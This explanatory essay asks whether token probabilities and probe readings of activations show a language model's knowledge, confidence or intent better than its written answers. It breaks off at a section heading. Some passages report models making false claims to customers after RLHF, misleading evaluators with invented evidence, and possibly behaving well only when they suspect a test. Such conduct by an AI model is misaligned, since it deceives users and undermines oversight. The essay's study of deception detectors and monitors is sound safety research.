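# Whether a language model's internal signals show its true state better than its words

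## The signals beneath the text and what a "true state" would be

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, outputs one piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. The user sees only the answer, but whoever runs the model can also record the probabilities and the long lists of numbers the network uses to compute them.

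Many researchers think these internal quantities are better evidence about a model than its answers are, and have built lie detectors, confidence estimates and safety monitors on that assumption. Here, a *signal* is any quantity a researcher can measure inside the model or in its output probabilities. The model's *true state* is what the model represents and acts on, such as a fact, a degree of certainty or a plan, regardless of what it writes. The term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

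### From a question to a word

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of the question can take up what stands at "capital" and "Australia". A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

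h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention step. A layer adds to the running total and does not replace it, so a researcher can stop at any depth and read the total so far. The vector that one layer holds for one token is an *activation*.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, its *logit*. A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With only three candidate words, and logits invented for the purpose, the step looks like this:

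| Next word | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Logarithm of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.705 | −0.35 |
| Sydney | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| Melbourne | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

The third column sums to 77.4, and 54.6 divided by 77.4 is 0.705. The last column holds the *logprobs*, the form in which software usually reports token probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change any probability. The difference between two answers' logits is their *margin*. The margin between Canberra and Sydney is 1.0, which means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

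A model that always picks the most likely token will write "Canberra", while one that samples according to the probabilities will write "Sydney" about one time in four. Either way, the reader sees only the chosen word, not the 26 per cent probability the model assigned to Sydney.

That loss is general. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) puts it as an inequality. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final activation, S the logits of the candidate answers and Ẑ the candidate with the highest logit. Then

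H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the quantity after the bar is available. Going from activation to logits to answer, uncertainty can grow or stay the same. It cannot shrink, because each quantity is computed from the one before. The paper's example is a model with two options, 0 and 1. The logit for option 0 is always 0. The logit for option 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1. Both numbers are below zero, so the model picks option 0 every time and its answers carry no information at all. Yet its probability for option 1 is 0.12 in the one case and 0.27 in the other, and anyone who reads the probabilities can recover the right answer without error.

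The inequality is the best theoretical reason for looking beneath the text, but it has two limits. It holds for an ideal reader of each quantity, but a real classifier with limited data can read an activation badly. It also covers only a single step. A model that writes out its reasoning feeds its own tokens back in and computes further, so a long written answer can contain something that no activation held at the end of the question.

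### Token probabilities and probes

The two signals researchers use most are token probabilities and activations. Token probabilities require no extra tools, and some companies return them to customers along with the text. Activations are harder to get because they usually require a copy of the model. They also come as a list of several thousand numbers, which a person can't interpret by reading it.

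To make sense of an activation, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from it. In its commonest form the probe is a weighted sum,

score = w·h + b,

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training had settled on weights (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1.5. The score would be 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, which a two-way version of softmax converts to a probability of 0.73. To find the weights, the researcher collects examples with known labels (true and false statements, say), runs the model on them, saves the activations and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups. The model itself does not change. In geometrical terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

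Activations can also encode a property that does not appear in the next-token probabilities. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists cases from earlier research in which probes recovered a sentence's grammatical tree, or the correct answer to a question for which the model had made up an answer.

Writers often call such signals "lower-level", meaning beneath the text rather than in the model's lowest layers. The earliest layers are a poor place to look for them. Barez and colleagues report that one method for translating activations into words gave its clearest results between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before that range the output was noise, and after it the activations mostly anticipated the next word.

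### Why the words might mislead

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. During *post-training*, people or other models compare its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network to produce more of the kind they preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward depends on the text, and Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that nothing in the process directly supervises the internal states. If raters like confident and agreeable answers, training can make the text more confident and agreeable while leaving what the model has computed about the facts largely unchanged.

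Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured such a drift in *Machine Bullshit*. They tested Llama-3-8b as an assistant to customers in a simulated shop, before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction. They either told the model in its prompt whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, or left this open. When they left it open, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9 per cent before RLHF to 84.5 per cent after it. When they told the model that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same products and took the probability of the first answer token as its internal belief. The model's claims had changed much more than its beliefs, and the researchers concluded that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

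The first half of that result holds without any assumption about the model's beliefs, because the researchers wrote the facts into the prompt and could see that the answers departed from them. The second half assumes the point in question, that a token probability is the model's belief and the written claim departs from it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives examples in which a model argued for its wrong answers more consistently after preference training with RLHF than before, and human evaluators found its invented evidence convincing. But preference training cannot fully explain the gap between signal and text, because Villuri and colleagues found that one small model already leaned heavily towards answering YES before it had received any.

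### The assumption in four premises

To say that a signal shows a model's true state better than its words is to make four claims at once:

1. The model has a state that is distinct from the text it writes.
2. The signal carries information about that state.
3. The signal reads that state, and not something else that happens to go along with it.
4. The signal does not bend under the pressures that bend the text.

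Any of these can fail while the others hold. A model asked for the population of an obscure village may have no view of the matter beyond the figure it happens to emit, and then there is nothing for a signal to reveal. (How stable and coherent a state must be before it counts as a belief is a further question, which research on truth probes has taken up.)

A probe's good score on labelled examples supports the claim that the signal carries information, but gives much less support to the claim that the probe detects the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical category but may only be recognising words. "The" is always an article, so a probe that has learned which activations belong to "the" will label it correctly even if the model doesn't represent articles as a class. Similarly, a probe for lies may be detecting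 length or tone if the lies in its training data are longer than the honest answers or come from prompts with a different tone.

Training can change a model's activations as well as its text. The reward is based on the text, but training on it changes the weights, which produce both. Activations have faced little direct pressure, mainly because developers have seldom rewarded or punished a model for them, though developers could start doing so.

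### Five kinds of state and the missing ground truth

How fully researchers can check a reading depends on the state they hope to read. For *knowledge*, they can look up the fact, but its truth doesn't establish that the model represents it. For *confidence*, they can collect many answers and see whether those with a signal of 70 per cent turn out right about 70 per cent of the time. If they do, the signal is a good forecast of correctness, but this doesn't establish that it is the model's own certainty, in the sense of something the model acts on.

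A *settled answer* comes closest to being observable. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced a model to answer before reasoning and compared that answer with the one it reached afterwards.

*Intent to deceive* is far harder to identify. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they have no reliable way to test a detector. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has opened the door before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Only the last is the kind of deception that worries AI developers, and a model's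 transcript rarely shows which kind is present. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has most likely learned a reflex rather than an intention to mislead her.

Smith and colleagues give two more reasons for doubt. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may be playing a role the prompt assigned it. And a prompt meant to induce lying may instead change what the model takes to be true, in which case the false statement is sincere. They propose testing for deception as animal researchers do, by changing the circumstances, including what the other party seems to believe, and checking whether the behaviour changes as a deceiver's would. They think this is difficult at best, and that for present models there may be no determinate answer about what they believe and want.

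*Suspicion of a test* matters because a model that recognises a safety evaluation may behave well only during that evaluation. Barez and colleagues count this among the main limits of judging a model by its outputs. If the model writes that the situation looks like a test, that is fairly good evidence that it suspects one, but it can also suspect one without writing so.

For most of these states, then, researchers train and evaluate their signals on stand-ins, such as an instruction to lie, a fact from an encyclopaedia, or a scenario they designed as a test. Every accuracy figure for a signal measures how well it predicts the stand-in.

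### How researchers score a signal

A lie detector's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of all pairs of one lie and one honest answer in which the lie gets the higher score. If a detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. The exception is the lie at 0.4 paired with the honest answer at 0.6. Sarfati and colleagues describe the measure as a bet on a random pair, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 means that the detector always ranks the pair correctly. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all six would not change the AUROC.

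Anyone using the detector must also choose a threshold. At 0.5 it catches two of the three lies and wrongly flags one of the three honest answers, which is a *false-positive rate* of 33 per cent. When deception is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If ten of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, a detector that catches nine of them with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent will also flag about 100 honest conversations, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

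*Calibration* is a different property, the agreement between confidence and results. If a model gets seven of ten answers right at 90 per cent confidence and five of ten right at 60 per cent, the gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which here is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Some studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90 per cent confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

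A signal can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a model assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time, its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers and so can't be used to pick out the errors.

### How researchers check a probe

A probe is itself trained, and a flexible one with enough data can learn a task that the model never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a text with its part of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed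 only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The second probe could memorise most of the random labels, so its 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

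Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that the method works best for properties of single words. Researchers who probe for something like truth or success therefore have to design their own controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when a researcher transplants it into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To account for this, the control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

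Passing a control shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov treats this as the main limitation of probing. The model and the probe are trained separately, so even an accurate probe may detect information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. This matters for true states because a state is something the model acts on. It matters less to someone who only wants a warning of deception, since a probe that detects a by-product of deception could still provide one as long as the two occur together.

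Researchers test whether a model uses a property by changing its activations. One approach is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and see whether behaviour suffers. Elazar and colleagues, in work that Belinkov reviews, removed grammatical properties this way and found that a property could be easy to decode but make little difference when it was gone. Giulianelli and colleagues, also in his review, instead used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that the probe had located something the model uses. A null result from removal is hard to interpret, however, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity.

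The other common intervention is *steering*. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. The direction may be the probe's own weights, or the average activation in one condition minus the average in another. Barez and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who subtracted the average activation on requests that a model accepts from the average on requests that it refuses. Moving activations along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused. Such an effect is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, provided that random directions of the same size do not have the same effect. It is weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Barez and colleagues note that steering can change several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally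 use, and that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another. If steering along a "deception" direction makes a model write more lies, the direction may encode an intention to deceive, a preference for fiction, or the expectation that a false sentence comes next.

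## A model that always answers YES

Researchers can write logic questions whose right answers are certain, which gives them exact labels to test a signal against. Villuri and colleagues used such questions to study Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered YES every time. Measurements of its internal signals still separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones very well.

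### The task

The test used 600 proofs, made by writing each of 30 logical structures in 20 versions about different topics. Each proof had 8 to 16 steps. The model read the premises and a candidate conclusion and had to reply with one word, YES or NO. Each proof appeared twice, once with the true conclusion and once with a *foil*, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single edit.

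Of the 600 foils, 527 reverse a statement, for example by adding a "not". Another 46 replace one thing named in the premises with another. The remaining 27 swap words between the two halves of a sentence. If the true conclusion is that the application builds and the module has passed its tests, the foil is that the module builds and the application has passed its tests. A language model wrote these foils, so they might carry traces of its style. As a check, the researchers generated 503 more by fixed rules, and Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too.

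Changing the order of the two options made no difference. Negating the question, so that NO became the right reply to a valid conclusion, lowered accuracy to 38 per cent. The model now answered NO 40 times, and 32 of those answers were to foils, where YES had become correct. Its errors depended on whether the conclusion was valid, so the model must have registered some difference between valid conclusions and foils.

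### Answer, margin and probe

To look for that difference, Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations at the position where the answer begins. They trained it on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested it on every structure. A probe that had only memorised its training proofs would fail this test. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, which gave layer 18 all 30 times. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, with at least 0.90 on every structure. On 73 foils built from essentially the same words as the true conclusion, it reached 0.897.

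The margin between YES and NO, which requires no training, ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The written answers were right exactly 50 per cent of the time and held no information because they never varied.

So the verdict was present in the activations, still mostly present in the logits, and gone from the text. The reason lies in how the model gets from one to the next. Because each logit is a row of the output matrix multiplied by the final activation h, the margin is

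m = (u_YES − u_NO) · h,

where u_YES and u_NO are the rows for the two words. This has the form of a linear probe, w·h + b, with weights the model itself supplies and b equal to zero. If the model must choose between the two words, it picks YES whenever m is above zero.

In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin m was above zero on all 1,200 trials, so the model always answered YES. The margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. It tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for foils, which shows that the weights were good. But the constant was wrong, and it kept the margin positive even for foils.

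The following margins are invented to show the effect on six conclusions:

| Conclusion | Right answer | Invented margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | YES | 5.2 | YES | YES |
| B | YES | 4.4 | YES | YES |
| C | NO | 3.7 | YES | YES |
| D | YES | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| E | NO | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| F | NO | 1.9 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has a higher margin than the invalid one in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Raising the threshold from zero to 3 increases the number of correct answers from three to five out of six. It doesn't change the margins, so the AUROC stays the same.

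### Repairing the answers with one number

Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real margins. They fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until each structure had been left out once. The threshold was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, since half of the conclusions were valid. This second method needs no labels, but it requires the share of valid conclusions, which someone asking a model real questions would rarely know.

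The number is also specific to a particular prompt. It gave 77 to 83 per cent accuracy when applied to a different phrasing with a similar offset, but only 63 to 75 per cent when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Ordinary prompting can also move the threshold. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and 81.9 per cent of the answers were correct. The margins' rank order changed much less (the rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.79). The examples seem to have mostly corrected the model's bias towards YES and taught it little about logic.

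Letting the model reason in writing before it answered helped more, raising its accuracy to 90.2 per cent. That is about the same as the 89.8 per cent that the probe achieved on activations from the one-word condition. An internal signal may therefore look far better than a model's words only because the model was limited to a one-word answer.

### Other prompts and larger models

A result from one model and one prompt might not generalize, so Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families, varying the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had their ordinary meaning, accuracy fell strongly as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance no matter how well the margin ranked the conclusions.

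The other 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. With these labels and one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced a margin AUROC of 0.03, which is an almost perfect ranking in the wrong direction. The model distinguished the two kinds of conclusion but assigned the wrong letter to each, and shifting the threshold cannot correct this.

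This kind of bias is common. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for the effect. Some language models favour Yes and others favour No. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models questions such as whether someone who "must" be at a party will probably be there. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where Yes was right and questions where No was right, and used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 scored above 0.5. Qwen3-0.6B again answered Yes almost every time. Qwen3-4B favoured No, though its answers in Villuri and colleagues' task had been close to evenly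 split.

Hasan and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of competence. Their data can't show whether this is correct, because they recorded the answers but not the margins. Qwen3-0.6B would also have scored zero on the logic task, even though its margin ranked the conclusions at 0.887.

In the logic task the offset disappears as models grow, and the gap between margin and probe nearly does:

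| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The probe's lead over the margin shrinks from about 0.08 to about 0.01, and at the two larger sizes its confidence interval barely excludes zero. The dip in the 8B model's written answers comes from 113 of its 1,200 replies, which contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids that problem.

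A lead of 0.01 can still matter for particular answers. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe correctly classified 63.4 per cent of them. But in this task, anyone who can see the token probabilities already has nearly everything the probe offers, without needing access to the model's internal signals.

This holds only for the question the model is answering. *What do your logits know?* reports an experiment in which models looked at a picture and said whether it contained, say, a blue sphere. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly carried information that affects the reply, such as how blurred the picture was. The activations also revealed the colours and number of other objects, which nobody had asked about. The margin between YES and NO on a logic question would likewise be of little use for finding out whether the model suspects it is being tested.

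### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with the probe can show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the threshold or change the prompt |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Read the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None, since there is no verdict to recover |

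"Absent" here means that no linear probe finds a verdict at any layer. A more flexible probe might find one, and the model might still reach one by reasoning in writing.

To check that the method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere, the researchers built a task on which it should find none. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, such as three units left and two units up. Each candidate conclusion states where the ant ends. Each foil, or false candidate, is the true end point of another ant's path, so the true and false candidates are the same set of coordinates in a different order. A probe that saw only the candidate scored 0.500, which is chance, as expected.

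Qwen3-0.6B answered YES throughout this task as well. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The model had apparently not computed the ant's position, and the probe did not learn to produce the answer on its own, even with 1,600 training examples. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The result for short paths does not fit well with the claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits. On the logic task, the small model's probe exceeded chance by 0.464, and the margin captured 0.387 of that, or about 83 per cent. On short paths it captured 0.087 of 0.204, or about 43 per cent. By this rough measure, when the model had only partly computed an answer, most of what it had computed was concealed, not just miscalibrated. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fits the threshold account better. Its answers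 on the maze were 52.5 per cent correct, its margin scored 0.799 at ranking them, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy to 70.9 per cent.

### What the probe detects

The scores of a validity probe at different layers of Qwen3-0.6B are one reason to think it detects validity rather than something simpler. The probe scored at most 0.60 up to layer 4, then improved through the middle layers and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. A probe that only recognised words should have scored well from the first layers. A simple measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion scored 0.759, and a separate text-encoding model scored 0.642.

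The profile shows that the model computes something, but an impression of plausibility would also take several layers to form. To separate validity from plausibility, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, without which validity can't be judged, and probed the model on the conclusion alone. This candidate-only probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the original premises and 0.828 with premises from a different proof.

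Much of the signal therefore comes from the conclusion itself. Negated sentences are the main source. The candidate-only probe reached 0.933 on them, and most of the foils in the main set reverse a statement. On foils that use the same words but swap who does what to whom, the candidate-only probe fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises still scored 0.915. That difference of 0.32 is the best evidence that the model checks the conclusion against its premises. Plausibility may also account for part of the margin's 0.887.

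The problem is worse when a model writes a free answer. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. They compared the probes with a baseline of ten features visible in the text, including its length, its format and whether it looked complete. When keyword matching decided correctness, the features scored 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two stronger language models judged correctness by a strict standard, the features scored 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe 0.818. Most of the models' wrong answers were fragments or half-conclusions, so they were easy to recognise.

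The keyword labels were also flawed. Keyword matching labelled 15.7 per cent of the answers correct, while the strict judges accepted 5.5 per cent. Because keyword matching depends on an answer's wording, a probe that detects wording will agree with the labels even if it does not detect correctness.

Probes can be more accurate than classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict what capability a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right about the feature in question 79 per cent of the time, against about 62 per cent for two text-only classifiers. This comparison has to be made separately for each task.

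### The earlier case for hidden knowledge

Researchers had already claimed that models know more than they write. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in free-form answers by four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They mainly found that errors were easier to detect from the activations at the answer itself than from those at the end of the sentence. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the best place to probe is "Hartford". For Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at the answer scored 0.85 on general-knowledge questions and 0.92 on mathematics. The best scores they reported from token probabilities were 0.75 and 0.71.

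Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on tasks it had not been trained on, and its advantage mostly disappeared. It rarely did better than token probabilities alone, except when the new task required skills similar to those in the training task. They concluded that models have several task-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

A probe might detect errors well by registering only that the model was unsure, without indicating which answer is right. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. In some groups of questions, including ones the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. Difficulty does not easily explain this result, because the probe was choosing among answers to the same question. Its choices could still depend on how the answers look, and for most datasets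 the researchers had labelled correctness with automatic rules.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found a similar gap: a probe trained to identify the correct option was right more often than the model. A second probe predicted the model's own choice, often with over 90 per cent accuracy. They attributed the gap to separate representations of knowledge and prediction. But comparing the first probe only with the model's chosen option ignores how strongly the model preferred that option over the others, and a simple bias towards one option could produce the same pattern.

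Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. For one question, let A be the correct answers among a large set of candidates and B the incorrect ones. The model's knowledge relative to a scoring method S is

K = (number of pairs with a in A, b in B and S(a) > S(b)) / (number of all such pairs).

*Hidden knowledge* exists if some score computed from activations gives a higher average K than every score computed from token probabilities. The experiment used about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. A linear probe produced the internal score. The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct.

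The probe had the highest K for all three models, on average 40 per cent higher than the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma-2-9B and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama-3-8B.

A probe can rank answers perfectly and still have its threshold in the wrong place. For example, one question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. There were two correct candidates and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a threshold of one half would have rejected every candidate, including the correct ones.

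The diagnosis from the logic task, a misplaced threshold, cannot explain the gap between the probe and the token probabilities, because K, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Part of the gap may come from training, since the probe learned from labelled answers to the same four kinds of question and the external scores did not. The claim also covers only the three external scores that Gekhman and colleagues tried.

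A high K also doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its internal truth signal draws on patterns in the answer it has generated. The candidate-only probe gave a similar result in logic. In 9 per cent of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, however, their probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. That would be hard to do from the look of an answer alone.

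The two studies' designs therefore support different conclusions. Villuri and colleagues have exact labels, a fixed answer format and a direct measurement of where the information disappears. When the model must pick YES or NO, its choice follows arithmetically from the margin, so the threshold diagnosis is secure. The claim that the probe reads the verdict the model uses is weaker, because it rests on correlation and the researchers did not test it by altering the activations. They also used artificial tasks in English and tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues worked with real facts and thousands of possible answers, but they can't locate as precisely where the knowledge is lost.

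Fixing a model's answers by adjusting one number also has no obvious counterpart for open questions. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual errors in which the model ranked another token above the right answer's first token. In eight models, raising the final activation's support for the right token to a level typical of successes moved it to first place in 83 to 92 per cent of these cases. But this edit differs for every question and requires knowing the answer in advance. When they instead removed a single direction associated with common words, only 2 to 5 per cent recovered. Even with the right first token, the full answer was correct only 30 to 38 per cent of the time.

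A different prompt can sometimes bring out such knowledge in text. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts, yet without reasoning first they could not reliably answer questions on 25 to 33 per cent. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly available. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that less capable models gained more from reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out in words some of the hidden knowledge that probes have revealed.

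## Token probabilities against stated confidence

When a model has to answer YES or NO, researchers can read its certainty from the probabilities of those two tokens. Most answers run to several tokens and can be worded in many ways, so researchers have to choose what to measure. They can also ask the model how sure it is. Researchers have disagreed about whether token probabilities or these statements are more accurate, partly because "confidence" can refer to several quantities.

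### The rival measures

*Sequence probability* is the probability of the whole answer. Since the model produces one token at a time, it is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the answer's tokens. Longer answers score lower simply because they have more factors. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens scores 0.73 and an answer of ten scores 0.35.

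*Length-normalised likelihood* corrects for this by taking the T-th root, which gives 0.9 in both cases. But this average can be high even when the one token that matters has a low probability. If nine tokens of an answer each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, the year the user asked for, has 0.10, the normalised score is still 0.79.

*P(True)* is the probability a model assigns to "True" when it judges a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Gekhman and colleagues used it as one of the external scores in their study. A general bias towards "True" would distort it, much as the bias towards YES distorted the logic answers.

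*Agreement among samples* needs no access to probabilities. The researcher runs the model several times with some randomness and counts how often it gives the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, proposed by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where c runs over the groups and p(c) is the share of the probability in each. It is zero if all the answers have one meaning. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) distinguishes it from scores that follow the uncertainty inside a single piece of reasoning.

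*Stated confidence* is whatever certainty the model expresses in its text, as a number or in words such as "almost certain".

### One fact in several wordings

Grouping by meaning matters because a token probability belongs to a string of words, not to a fact. In this invented example, two models say who wrote *Frankenstein*:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 0.45 | 0.45 |
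| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mary W. Shelley | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bram Stoker | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Lord Byron | 0 | 0.15 |
| **Probability of the right author** | **0.95** | **0.45** |
| **Entropy over wordings** | **1.19** | **1.01** |
| **Semantic entropy** | **0.20** | **1.01** |

Both models give their top answer a probability of 0.45. Model A is almost certain who the author is but splits its probability among different forms of the name, while model B is nearly undecided between two people. Entropy over wordings even makes model A look less certain than model B. Length normalisation doesn't correct this, because the probability missing from model A's top answer went to other correct answers.

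Semantic entropy gets this case right, but it requires several runs and a reliable way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. It also measures how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct, so a model that repeats one mistake ten times scores zero. For *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On 36.5 per cent of the questions, all ten were wrong. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples, but that score is based on how many of them were correct, whereas someone without the answer key can count only how many agree.

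### The early findings, 2022 to 2024

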